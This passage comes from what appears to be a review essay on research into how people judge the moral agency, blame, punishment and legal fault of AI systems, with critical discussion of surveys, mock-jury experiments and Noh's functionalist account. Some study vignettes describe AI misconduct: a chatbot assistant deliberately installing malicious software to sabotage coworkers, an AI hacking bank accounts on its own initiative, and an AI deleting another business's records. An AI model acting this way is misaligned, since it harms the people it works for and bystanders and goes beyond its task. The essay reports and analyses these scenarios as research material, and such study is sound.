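Here λ is the item's loading, and τ is the answer someone would give if their underlying view were at zero. Researchers usually test for invariance by checking whether the same items group together for humans and machines, then whether the loadings match, and finally whether the values of τ match. They can take a difference between the average scores as a difference in what people think of humans and machines only if all three hold.

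Items about programming seem unlikely to pass the last step. People can reasonably debate whether a robot only does what its programming dictates, but the question hardly makes sense for a human. Suppose participants rate a human two points lower than a robot on one of the four dependency items because humans don't have programs. The human's average dependency score would then be half a point lower, even if participants thought the human and the robot were otherwise equally independent. Half a point is about the size of the overall gap between the human and the AI on the morality items in the cliff experiment.

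Researchers often report statistics that don't test invariance. For each experiment, Dong and colleagues report one factor analysis of the morality items, combining participants who judged the human with those who judged the AI. The items fit together well, but the analysis can't show whether they worked the same way for both. *The AI Double Standard* reports separate alphas for the human and the chatbot. They are nearly identical, which is mildly reassuring, but τ could still differ. A perfect rating in the HRI Scale Database wouldn't establish invariance either, because a scale can meet the database's criterion on factor structure without any comparison between groups.

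A questionnaire item can stop working when researchers apply it to a new kind of machine. Liew and colleagues also used the Godspeed questionnaire, an established measure of people's impressions of robots. They dropped two of its five items on human-likeness, about communicating in a humanlike way and communicating smoothly, because the items performed so poorly for chatbots. They suggest that students saw fluent language as a normal function of a chatbot rather than a human trait. Moral items could change in the same way. "It knows right from wrong" might make people think of conscience when they rate a person and of content filters when they rate a chatbot.

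### Measures of agency without morality

In 2024, Trafton, McCurry and colleagues argued that the field had no accepted measure of perceived agency and proposed one. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024), they hold that people perceive agency in something when they think its actions come mainly from its "internal thoughts and feelings" and less from its environment. The scale's thirteen items include whether the robot has goals, can create new ones and adapts to different situations. For two unusual items, participants rate how well they imagine the robot would act in a local theater production and host a dinner party.

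This scale meets all thirteen of the catalog's criteria, but none of its items mentions right, wrong or blame. A dishonest person with good social skills would score as well on it as an honest person with the same skills. This is acceptable in a measure of agency, but we can't use the scores to measure moral agency. In *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots*, Frazier, McCurry and colleagues likewise treat agency as something that may affect moral trust, which implies that the two are different.

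Another difference from Banks's scale is that Trafton and colleagues contrast an agent with something driven by its environment, while Banks contrasts it with something controlled by its programmers or other humans. A robot vacuum cleaner that ignores its surroundings and follows a fixed route is not driven by its environment, but it depends entirely on its program.

*Toward RAPS* (2024) introduces another instrument, the Robot Autonomy Perception Scale, because there had been little work on measuring how autonomous people think robots are. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) measured agency with items from Gray, Gray and Wegner's 2007 study, including one about telling right from wrong. Their agency score therefore includes a moral capacity, whereas Trafton and colleagues leave morality out.

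### A car as responsible as a chimpanzee

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, measured moral agency separately from mental agency, and for many more machines than earlier studies. They recruited a sample of Americans representative by age, sex and ethnicity. The 975 people who passed every attention check each rated 13 of 26 entities, after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each. The entities were 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a plate, a river, a corporation and several animals.

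The moral agency score was the average of two ratings from 0 to 100. One was the answer to "How morally wrong would it be for this entity to harm a person?" The other was how much the entity would "deserve to be held morally responsible for causing a negative outcome".

An adult human had an average rating of 94.28 and a plate 9.33. The lowest-rated AI was Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, at 23.20, about the same as a crab. ChatGPT was rated about the same as a cat. The highest-rated AI was a Tesla Full Self-Driving car at 54.58, and its rating did not differ significantly from a chimpanzee's.

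These results don't show that people consider the car as much of a moral agent as a chimpanzee, because both questions can be read in other ways. The wrongness question doesn't clearly separate how wrong the entity would be from how bad the event would be. This ambiguity would help explain why the plate scored above zero, although no theory holds that a plate can do wrong. It would also favor the car, which can easily kill people. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the severity of the possible harm may have raised the car's score.

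The responsibility question comes closer to measuring blame, but some participants may have had humans in mind. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their questions can't fully separate an AI from its owners, operators or developers, although a supplementary analysis suggested this was unlikely to explain their findings. The car's description named Tesla as its designer and mentioned human supervision. Participants rated corporations higher in moral agency than any of the AIs, so anyone thinking partly of Tesla would have raised the car's score.

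The two questions had an alpha of 0.82, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69. If the alpha was calculated across all 26 entities, as seems likely, much of the correlation may come from obvious cases, such as plates, which score low on both questions, and adult humans, who score high on both. People could still answer the two questions differently about a car. An average of about 55 could mean that participants thought it would be very wrong for the car to harm someone but didn't think the car would be very responsible.

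The ratings of mental capacities also suggest that participants judged moral agency by more than how much of a mind something seemed to have. The car matched a chimpanzee in moral agency but only a chicken in mental agency, which here meant planning and self-control. Cicero, a program that negotiates and deceives in the board game Diplomacy, was rated highest of the AIs in mental agency but above only two others in moral agency. Across the AIs, mental agency and experience together accounted for just 11% of the variation in moral agency ratings.

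People gave somewhat higher moral agency ratings to machines that they credited with more mental capacity, which is weak support for internal consistency. The study may have missed the capacities that matter most, because participants didn't rate whether each AI could tell right from wrong.

When Ladak and colleagues analyzed all 26 entities together, experience (the capacity to feel) was related to moral agency for the AIs but not for the other entities. Perhaps people take feeling for granted in a human and consider it only when judging a machine, as Himma's view would lead us to expect. Or the scale may work differently for AIs than for the other entities.

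### One bad assistant and all the others

*The AI Double Standard* reports two experiments that measured moral agency as expected behavior. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely an assistant was to do six good things, such as "save someone in danger even if they might get hurt", and six bad ones, such as breaking the law after an authority figure told them not to. The researchers call these ratings positive and negative moral agency.

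In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about a chatbot assistant or a human personal assistant. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupts everyone else's work. In the other, it downloads ordinary software and does its job. Participants then rated that assistant and assistants of the same kind in general. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the questions covered all AIs and all humans.

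| Negative moral agency of the whole group | After the ordinary story | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One fictional saboteur raised the score for AIs in general by more than a point but had no detectable effect on the score for humans in general. The researchers suggest that people don't yet have enough experience with AIs to hold stable moral views about them.

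That would be a failure of stability, but possibly in people's beliefs about AIs rather than in their concept of moral agency. One machine's behavior can be good evidence about others, because many of them may run on the same software. Someone with a fixed idea of wrongdoing could therefore reasonably become more worried about AIs after hearing about Ezal, though less reasonably because the story is invented. Either way, these scores may depend on what AI news participants have recently heard.

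The researchers also asked all participants whether they thought AIs could ever be moral agents. The main results held when they took these answers and other individual differences into account. This is the only one of these measures that uses the term "moral agents" in a question to participants, but a one-word answer reveals little about what they take the term to mean. For example, Himma and Floridi could both answer yes, but Himma would be thinking of a future conscious machine and Floridi of a program that sets drug doses.

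### Whether the results can be compared

The instruments share a label but measure different things.

| Measure | What participants rate | What could raise the score apart from moral agency |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Morality, and dependence on programming or other human control (reversed) | Approval of what the machine did |
| Dong and colleagues | Banks's morality items only | The same |
| Liew and colleagues | Banks's morality items, and agency in positive wording | Liking the chatbot |
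| Trafton and colleagues | Goals, adaptability and social skill | Competence |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mental capacities, including telling right from wrong | Non-moral abilities such as planning |
| Ladak and colleagues | How wrong it would be for the entity to harm someone, and how responsible it would be | Severe harm, or a company to blame |
| *The AI Double Standard*, ratings | How likely the entity is to do good and bad things | Expecting it to follow instructions |
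| *The AI Double Standard*, yes or no | Whether an AI could ever be a moral agent | An undemanding idea of what a moral agent is |

Converting the scores to a common range can make them look more comparable than they are. On a range from 0 to 100, the AI driver in the cliff experiment averaged about 52, close to the 55 that Ladak and colleagues found for the Tesla in their American study. But the human driver in the cliff experiment averaged only 63, while an adult human in the American study scored 94. If the two measures were interchangeable, the human scores should have been close too.

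The choice of measure can change whether people seem to see more moral agency in humans or in AIs. In the study by Ladak and colleagues, every AI scored far below an adult human. In the second experiment of *The AI Double Standard*, however, AIs in general scored slightly above humans in general on positive moral agency (4.71 against 4.47). Those participants may have expected AIs to behave better than people, but they probably didn't think AIs were fuller moral agents.

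Comparisons within a single study are safer because everyone answers the same questions, though comparing a human with a machine still requires measurement invariance, meaning that the questions measure the same thing for both. The direction of an effect can also hold across studies. For example, bad conduct lowered the driver's score on Banks's morality items in one study and the assistant's score for positive moral agency in another, whether the one who behaved badly was a human or a machine.

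## Blame, punishment and legal fault for harm done by AI systems

People commit to very little when they rate a machine's moral agency on a scale. They might answer differently if somebody had to be punished or pay for the damage. Researchers have tried to approach that situation by asking people whether to punish an AI, who caused the harm it did, and how much of a victim's loss each party should be responsible for.

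### Wanting to punish an AI

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents online about a proposal to make autonomous machines legal persons. Each participant read about an offense in medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, with or without a human supervisor. Participants rated the offender from 0 to 3:

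| Average rating | AI or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

On a scale from −2 to 2, participants who judged a machine mostly doubted that punishment would deter it (−0.75) or serve as retribution (−0.89), though they thought it could reform (0.55). They also opposed giving machines two things that legal punishment seems to presuppose, the right to own assets (−0.96) and physical independence (−0.55). A machine that owns nothing can't pay damages, and it is hard to imagine imprisoning one that has no physical independence.

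Lima and colleagues see a contradiction in people wanting to punish machines while thinking that punishment would be neither effective nor feasible. However, few people held the average view on punishment. Ratings for the machines averaged 1.42 on a four-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.28, which is possible only if roughly 32% to 43% of participants chose no punishment and 27% to 37% chose the maximum. At most about 7% can have chosen no punishment for the human. So people largely agreed that a human offender should be punished, but two people picked at random would have only slightly better than even odds of agreeing on whether a machine should be.

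Some of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from disagreement between people. Those who wanted more punishment also tended to have more faith in it as a deterrent (correlation 0.34) and as retribution (0.28). But these correlations are weak, and Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted some punishment despite its drawbacks, so many people must have held both attitudes.

The two views can be consistent. Someone can think a dying war criminal deserves prison and also expect the sentence to achieve nothing. The deterrence question was about deterring the machine, whereas a person might want to warn the companies that build such machines. The legal scholars Abbott and Sarch argue in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* that punishing an AI could deter others and express condemnation, although they conclude that the drawbacks outweigh these benefits. Someone who wants an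 AI deleted also has no reason to want it to own money.

Lima and colleagues found that participants who thought machines could reform wanted no more punishment than those who didn't (a correlation of −0.02). This finding counts against their own suggestion that people may mainly want to reform the machine.

The low awareness rating is harder to reconcile with the wish to punish. In the recklessness experiments, people mostly blamed a robot they thought knew what it was doing, but here many wanted to punish a machine they thought was barely aware of its actions. This is inconsistent if they believe that punishment requires a guilty mind, but not if they have a functionalist conception of moral agency or if by "punish" they meant something like retraining.

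The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Participants first considered whether punishing machines makes sense, then read about a harm, and then said how much punishment the machine involved should get. They may have thought the first answer through and given the second in anger. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which people gave up some of their own money to reduce the payout of a computer program that had cheated them, though they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to the computer.

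Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to harm by an AI leaves victims feeling that nobody has really answered for it. Punishing the AI might not close the gap. Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, found that people punish machines for wrongdoing but get less sense of justice from it than from punishing a human. On this evidence, the wish to punish and the belief that punishment works are best treated as separate attitudes, and many people hold both without having worked out how they fit together.

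### Who caused the bank hack

Most harm done by an AI also involves a user who gave it a task and a company that built it. Carro and Lagnado studied how people judge all three, using the bank-hacking story described earlier. In their first experiment, 50 people read about a user, Henry Brown, who asks an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated the AI, on scales from 0 to 100, as much more of a cause than Henry (80 against 42), more to blame (78 against 45) and better able to foresee the outcome (68 against 38).

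Participants also explained their ratings, and about 26% of the explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% autonomy, 18% a broken norm and 6% the agent's capabilities. People give much the same reasons when they blame one another, so many participants seem to have applied their ordinary idea of blame to the AI.

Their second experiment used three versions of the story, ranging from misuse, in which Henry orders the hack, to misalignment, in which the AI pursues a goal nobody gave it. Participants considered Henry the main cause when he had ordered the hack (82 against 62 for the AI), and the AI the main cause when it had chosen the method, whether or not it had also chosen the goal (about 80 against 50 for Henry).

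Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI instructed Henry and he did the hacking.

| Average blame | Instructed to hack the bank | Instructed only to make money |
|---|---|---|
| AI that did the hacking | 47 | 74 |
| Human who did the hacking | 87 | 94 |
| Human who gave the instruction | 87 | 50 |
| AI that gave the instruction | 57 | 26 |

Participants blamed the AI 27 points less when it was following orders than when the crime was its own idea, but following orders barely reduced the human's blame. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse and an AI as much less so. If so, participants applied the same rule to both, that control matters for blame. The difference would then reflect their beliefs about what humans and AIs can do, not a disagreement about what blame is. But Carro and Lagnado didn't ask participants how free they thought each agent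 was, so the explanation remains a guess.

### How people judge the developer

The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Henry ordered the hack, the company had learned in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where he asked only for money, the company had skipped proper security tests, and Henry left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

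| Average blame | User ordered the hack | User asked only for money |
|---|---|---|
| User | 88 | 36 |
| AI | 49 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 82 |

The developer got a lot of blame in both stories. Participants recognized that the developer who had seen the test results could better foresee the harm (81 against 62), yet they didn't blame it more, even though knowing about a danger is usually worse than failing to check for it. The stories also differed in how badly Henry, the user, behaved, and participants may have shifted some of the blame from the developer to him when he was malicious.

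Carro and Lagnado see these results as evidence against a responsibility gap, because people kept blaming humans even when the AI had chosen to commit the crime. But the developer had done something wrong in both stories, and testing for a gap would require a story in which the developer had taken reasonable care.

They also report that mentioning the developer reduced blame for the user, Henry, from 50 to 36 but left the AI's unchanged. But the 50 comes from a story in which Henry wants the money for a political campaign, and the story with the developer leaves that out, so the developer may not explain the whole drop. In the first experiment, which also left out the campaign, Henry's blame was 45. A fall from 45 to 36 could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

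The last experiment gives stronger evidence that blame depends on how a story divides up the parties. It described the same AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, and participants rated each separately. They gave the model 70 points of blame, the tool 79 and Henry 28. In the first experiment, Henry got 45 for doing the same thing. Participants could give everyone 100, so blaming a second component didn't require them to blame Henry less. Describing a machine as two parts shouldn't change how much its user is to blame, so this result is a failure of stability.

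In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2023) asked 572 people what damages users and developers should owe in 37 cases of harm by machines. Participants held both legally responsible but expected developers to pay more.

### Mock jurors who blamed the AI

In an American civil trial, jurors may have to divide fault into percentages that determine how much the victim receives. An AI system can't be one of the parties because it isn't a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked what jurors would do with any fault they would otherwise have assigned to the AI.

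They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree and gave each two of four stories, in all of which the victim loses $100,000:

- A fan clones an influencer's voice to make fake kidnapping recordings, and a scammer uses one to trick her husband.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, ignoring the AI's warning to see a doctor first.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later repeats long excerpts to strangers.
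- A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his website, and it deletes a neighbor's business records from the server they share.

Participants first learned that a party has legally relevant fault if it failed to take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI (its "deployer") and the AI itself. In the second phase, they learned that the AI isn't a legal person and divided the fault again without it. In the third, they learned rules for turning fault into money and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed the payments.

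In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. They did so in about 40% of answers about the novel and 37% about the deleted records, but in only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet, where the AI had contributed little or nothing to the harm. So people responded sensibly to what the AI had done, but they were divided on whether it could be at fault when it had done something harmful.

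Participants may not have been thinking of moral agency. None of the three legal tests mentions consciousness, intention or free will, and a participant could apply them to an AI as if checking a product against a standard. That would explain why people who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they use were hardly more likely to fault the AI in the stories. The correlations were 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and the true value of either could be zero. Two-thirds of participants rated AI's capacity for both pain and pleasure at zero.

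The participants who blamed the AI meant different things by it. One treated the AI as a culprit in its own right. This participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted records because it hadn't checked with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave the AI 35% but treated it as an extension of the company, adding that "it can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

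### Where the AI's share of the fault went

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for fault that jurors first assign to the AI and then, once they can no longer do so, shift to the victim or user instead of the deployer. They measure it in two ways, which three participants illustrate. All three began by assigning 10% of the fault for the leaked novel to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

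| Second answer | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% |

A moved the AI's whole 15% to the deployer, so none of it leaked to the victim or user. B scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, so the victim's became 10 ÷ 85, or about 12%. This is *absolute* leakage, because 8 of the AI's 15 points went to the victim and user. C gave the victim and user more than their proportional shares, which is both absolute and *proportional* leakage.

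Of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73%) showed absolute leakage. In 23 of these the fault leaked only to the victim, in 31 only to the user, and in 17 to both. Only 26 of 95 answers (27%) showed proportional leakage.

The 73% seems alarming only if we think the deployer should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer generally answers for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues give arguments for that view without fully committing to it. Someone who removes the AI and keeps the other parties' shares of fault in the same proportion has not turned against the victim. American courts often do the same when a party at fault can't pay.

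The 27% is better evidence that removing the AI changes how people see the other parties, but it may be too high. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some participants may just have changed their minds about the case, as people do when they answer a question twice.

### What leakage costs a victim

How much the victim loses depends on the state's rules. Under *comparative negligence*, the court deducts the victim's share of the fault from the compensation. Under *contributory negligence*, a victim with any fault gets nothing, though some states deny compensation only when the victim's share reaches 50%. If one defendant can't pay, under *proportionate liability* the victim can collect only the other defendant's share. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect everything owed from any defendant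 at fault, or in some states only from one with at least 51% of the fault.

We can apply these rules to the three participants' second answers:

| What the victim receives | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and deployer can both pay | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
| User can't pay, proportionate liability | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| User can't pay, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
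| User can't pay, joint and several liability from 51% | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

All rows except the last assume comparative negligence. If the user can't pay, the 8-point difference between A and B costs the victim $8,000 under proportionate liability but $43,000 under the 51% rule, because B's deployer falls just below the threshold. The three participants agreed completely about the case while the AI was on the list, and differed only after it was removed.

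Jurors who disliked such a result could avoid it by adjusting their percentages. Nguyen and colleagues expected some to do so in the third phase, but few did. Among participants who learned a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only rules without a threshold. None of the four threshold rules had a significant effect by itself, but together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (p = 0.036).

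None of the participants who crossed a threshold and explained why mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the story didn't say so. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% but gave almost the same explanation as before. These people may have looked for reasons to support the payment they wanted, much as participants in other experiments may have adjusted their view of what a robot knew to fit the blame they thought it deserved.

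Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting jurors to invent fault for rich companies. This would protect victims when the user can't pay, but not when fault is shifted to the victims themselves. The conclusion about jurors is less certain, because although the estimated effect of joint and several liability was only 0.6 points, the confidence interval extends to 7.5. In each phase, the researchers also reminded participants of the percentages they had given before, which probably discouraged them from changing their answers. Real jurors would see no such reminder and would argue with one another before deciding.

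### Asking lay people to divide responsibility

Courts and regulators may have to choose which parties to list when they ask who is at fault, and the list affects the answers. Removing the AI from the list led some mock jurors to judge the victim or user more harshly, and listing the AI as two components made people judge its user more leniently. The mock-jury study can't show whether telling participants that the AI couldn't be at fault would have had the same effect on its own, because they were told this just as the AI was removed from the list.

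Courts normally list only humans and companies when dividing fault. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a Colorado law passed in 2026 divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions. But jurors who think the AI was partly at fault then have to decide for themselves who should take the AI's share. One mock juror gave it all to the company because "its creator should bear the burden", while others gave some of it to the victim. A court that wants the deployer to answer for its AI should tell jurors so, although nobody has yet tested whether they would comply.

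Keeping the AI on the form creates a different problem, because nobody pays its share. If the court had used the original answer that A, B and C all gave, the deployer and user together would have paid the victim $75,000, no more than under C's revised answer.

A court could instead let jurors assign fault to the AI and then automatically add that share to the deployer's. A, B and C would then all have produced the same award. But this rule would misrepresent the juror who gave the AI 65% and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because it would change a finding that the company had done nothing wrong into one that it was mostly at fault. The rule would be about right for the juror who thought that the AI could do only what the company allowed.

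The sizes of the shares are also less reliable than their order. Participants answered factual questions about whether each human or corporate party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When their answers were worse for one party than for another, they gave that party at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if they had assigned the shares at random. But when their answers were the same for two parties, the shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random. Lay people can therefore say fairly consistently who was more at fault, but their answers aren't precise enough for rules that depend on the difference between 50% and 51%.

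## The argument that people do share a practical concept

People may share a practical concept of robot moral agency even though they disagree about whether a robot can deserve blame. This concept would help them decide who should answer for a harm, whether or not the robot is conscious. Some people blame a robot while denying that it has feelings, which seems confused if blame requires a conscious culprit, but may make sense if they are using this practical concept. The philosopher Hyungrae Noh has made the most direct case for this view.

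### Noh's three claims

Noh (2025), in *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, starts from a version of the functionalist conception on which we should count some existing AI systems as moral agents because doing so benefits the people those systems affect. Suppose a hospital's AI gives a patient the wrong dose. On this view, if we count the AI as a moral agent, the humans who helped cause the error can face blame or sanctions, whether or not they intended it, and the patient has someone to turn to.

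Noh argues that ordinary people think in much the same way, and makes three claims about them:

- They treat certain real AI systems as moral agents without attributing consciousness or free will to them.
- When they hold such a system responsible, they spread the responsibility to its users, programmers and manufacturers.
- They do so even when they don't think those humans did anything wrong.

Noh describes the method as "meta-analyzing psychological experiments", but the chapter probably compares published findings rather than pooling their effect sizes, as a statistical meta-analysis would. The chapter is only nine pages long, and pooling would be hard because researchers have measured blame, punishment and wrongness on scales that aren't interchangeable. Noh had earlier cited the Robovie interviews, both fertilizer experiments and the survey on punishing AI as evidence that people hold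 machines responsible. The three claims have to fit those studies whichever method the chapter uses.

Researchers rarely ask participants about moral agency directly. Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026), in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, covered 36 studies and had to rely partly on other indicators, such as blame. Bonnefon et al. (2024), in *The moral psychology of artificial intelligence*, sort findings under "moral agents" and "moral patients" but add that they don't mean that lay people use the terms that way. So when researchers write that people treat an AI as a moral agent, they are using their own term to describe participants who mostly just rated how much to blame it.

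### Whether people look for feeling

Average ratings support Noh's first claim. Ladak and colleagues found that Americans thought ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock but gave it about as much moral agency as a cat, which is still not much. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) asked about imaginary robots of silicon and steel that were disposed to behave exactly like certain living beings. People largely denied that the robots would have the sensations they attributed to the living beings. If people blame robots, then, it is probably not because they think robots feel.

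Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by changing what people believed about a machine. They analyzed the answers of 625 people in Britain, who read about nine incidents involving "Alice". In one she digs through an unmarked grave, in another she plagiarizes song lyrics, and in a third she swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. Alice was either a human or one of four machines, described as having high or low agency (the ability to plan and act) and high or low experience (the ability to feel). Participants rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong each action was.

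The researchers then estimated how people combine harm (*H*) and intention (*I*) into a judgment of wrongness, with all three on a scale from 0 to 1:

wrongness = *a* + *bH* + *cI* + *dHI*.

The last two columns of the table apply their estimates to two extreme cases.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Severe accident (*H* = 1, *I* = 0) | Severe deliberate harm (*H* = 1, *I* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
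| Human | 0.161 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.226 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.198 | 0.215 | 0.222 | 0.310 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Machine with low agency | 0.198 | 0.380 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

People judged the low-agency machine largely by the damage it did. They judged it more harshly than a human for accidental harm and less harshly for deliberate harm. Averaged over all combinations of harm and intention, its score differed from the human's by 0.068, or about a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. For the high-agency machine, the difference was 0.030.

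The formulas omit experience because none of its effects was significant in both of Zhang and colleagues' statistical models. This fits Noh's argument. If people thought a moral agent must be able to feel, describing Alice as able to feel should have made their judgments of her more like their judgments of a human.

Experience did change the weight of harm in one of the two models, so the experiment doesn't prove that feeling is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues also asked about wrongness rather than blame. Their measure of agency includes telling right from wrong, so the experiment can't separate planning from moral understanding.

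Their conclusion that people give intention more weight when a machine has more agency is even less well supported. They reached it after dropping a term that was significant in only one model. With that term included, at the median level of harm, more agency leaves the weight of intention about the same in one model and lowers it in the other. The finding about accidents is better supported, because in both models people gave less weight to accidental harm when the machine had more agency.

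More recently, Boyoung Kim reports that people judging workplace accidents treated desire, belief and intent as less relevant to a robot's accountability than to a human's. The result appears in an abstract in Veritas Research Center's *Philosophy & AI 4* (2026), the program of a conference in Seoul. Kim also built a scale from Floridi and Sanders's three criteria (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) and found that scores on it were associated with how accountable people held a robot. Noh's first claim predicts something like this, although people may also take a robot's autonomy as a sign that it has a mind.

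### Free will, souls and choice

The best evidence against the first claim comes from *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020). Participants read about a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human. In one version the machine is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same behavior. In the other, it might behave differently each time given the same inputs. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the machine probably had a conscious mental life. The average was 2.54 for the deterministic machine and 4.17 for the other, although participants were told nothing about the machine's feelings.

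In a later experiment, 152 people rated the humanoid's consciousness, free will, knowledge of right and wrong, moral responsibility, and two other aspects of agency. The six ratings formed a scale with an alpha of 0.898, which implies an average correlation of about 0.6 between them. So people who held the humanoid more responsible also tended to think it freer and more conscious, which Noh's account gives no obvious reason to expect.

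Noh could answthat the correlation shows only that people who gave higher ratings for consciousness tended to give higher ratings for responsibility. Someone who rates the machine 5 for responsibility and 2 for consciousness, and someone who rates it 6 and 3, fit that pattern, yet both hold it responsible while doubting that it is conscious. Some of the correlation must also come from combining people who had read different versions. And Noh's claim is about real AI systems, whereas this humanoid could pass for a person. But if people require consciousness in a humanoid and not in a chatbot, they aren't applying one simple concept to both.

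The claim about free will depends on what people mean by the term. In *Bringing free will down to earth*, Monroe, Dillon and Malle (2014) had people judge agents that differed in whether they could choose and whether they had a soul. Judgments of free will and blame depended heavily on the ability to choose and hardly at all on having a soul.

A participant might therefore say that a robot has no free will, meaning that it has no soul or can't depart from its programming, and still blame it for what it chose to do on purpose. That blame doesn't depend on metaphysics, but it does depend on choice and intention, which are mental capacities. This practical concept is therefore more demanding than Noh's, which counts a system as an agent if people benefit from our treating it as one. It is also closer to the concept we apply to one another.

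### Letting a machine make the decision

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray cite Monroe and colleagues for nearly the opposite view, that people think morality requires a complete human mind. In nine studies, Bigman and Gray asked people how acceptable it was for a machine, rather than a human, to make decisions about driving, parole, surgery and military strikes. People objected to the machine making the decision even when the decision turned out well in the story.

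Bigman and Gray also asked people to rate how much the decision-maker could think and feel, and estimated how much of the difference in acceptability those ratings accounted for. The shares in the table follow from their estimates.

| Decision | Acceptability, human (1–5) | Acceptability, machine (1–5) | Share of the gap linked to agency | Share linked to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 49% | 11% |
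| Risky surgery on a child | 2.81 | 1.91 | 51% | 82% |
| Drone strike | 2.97 | 1.69 | 16% | 67% |
| Drone strike, reworded | 2.77 | 1.65 | 38% | 48% |

(The shares for surgery exceed 100% because the machine would have come out slightly ahead of the doctor if people had thought their minds equal.)

Feeling seems to matter much more here than it did for Zhang and colleagues, but the wording of the stories explains some of the difference. In the surgery story and the first drone story, participants read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion". When Bigman and Gray left that out of the drone story, the share linked to experience fell from 67% to 48%. In the parole story, which never mentioned it, the share was 11%.

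These figures also don't establish causation, because people who dislike the idea of a machine deciding may rate its mind lower for that reason. In a later study, Bigman and Gray raised the machine's perceived capacity to feel, but people were not more willing to let it decide. Making its expertise especially obvious did increase their willingness.

This limits what "treating as a moral agent" can cover, but it doesn't refute Noh, because letting someone make a decision is different from blaming them for it. Most people wouldn't let a drunk man drive, but they would blame him if he crashed. Similarly, people who hold a machine responsible for a bad decision may still think it shouldn't have been allowed to make one.

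### Who else has to answer

Noh's second claim is well supported. In the 2026 experiments on divided blame, people assigned users and developers large shares of the blame even when the AI had chosen to do the harm. Yet someone with the standard conception would also blame users and developers. If a car's brakes fail, we blame the manufacturer or the mechanic without thinking the brakes are moral agents.

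In the train and missile experiments, between about a sixth and a half of participants refuse to judge a robot, and those who refuse often say that the blame belongs to its programmers. They agree with Noh about the humans but reject the first claim outright. Widespread agreement that humans must answer for what a machine does is therefore poor evidence that people share a concept of *robot* moral agency.

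The third claim is more distinctive, because on most views people who have done nothing wrong don't deserve blame. The evidence for it is thin. Henry Brown, the user who asked an AI only to make money quickly, still got a fair amount of blame when the AI hacked bank accounts. That would support Noh's claim if participants thought Henry had done nothing wrong, but they may have thought he was careless to give an AI such an open-ended order. The developers in those stories had all been careless, and the mock jurors had learned that fault requires a lack of reasonable care.

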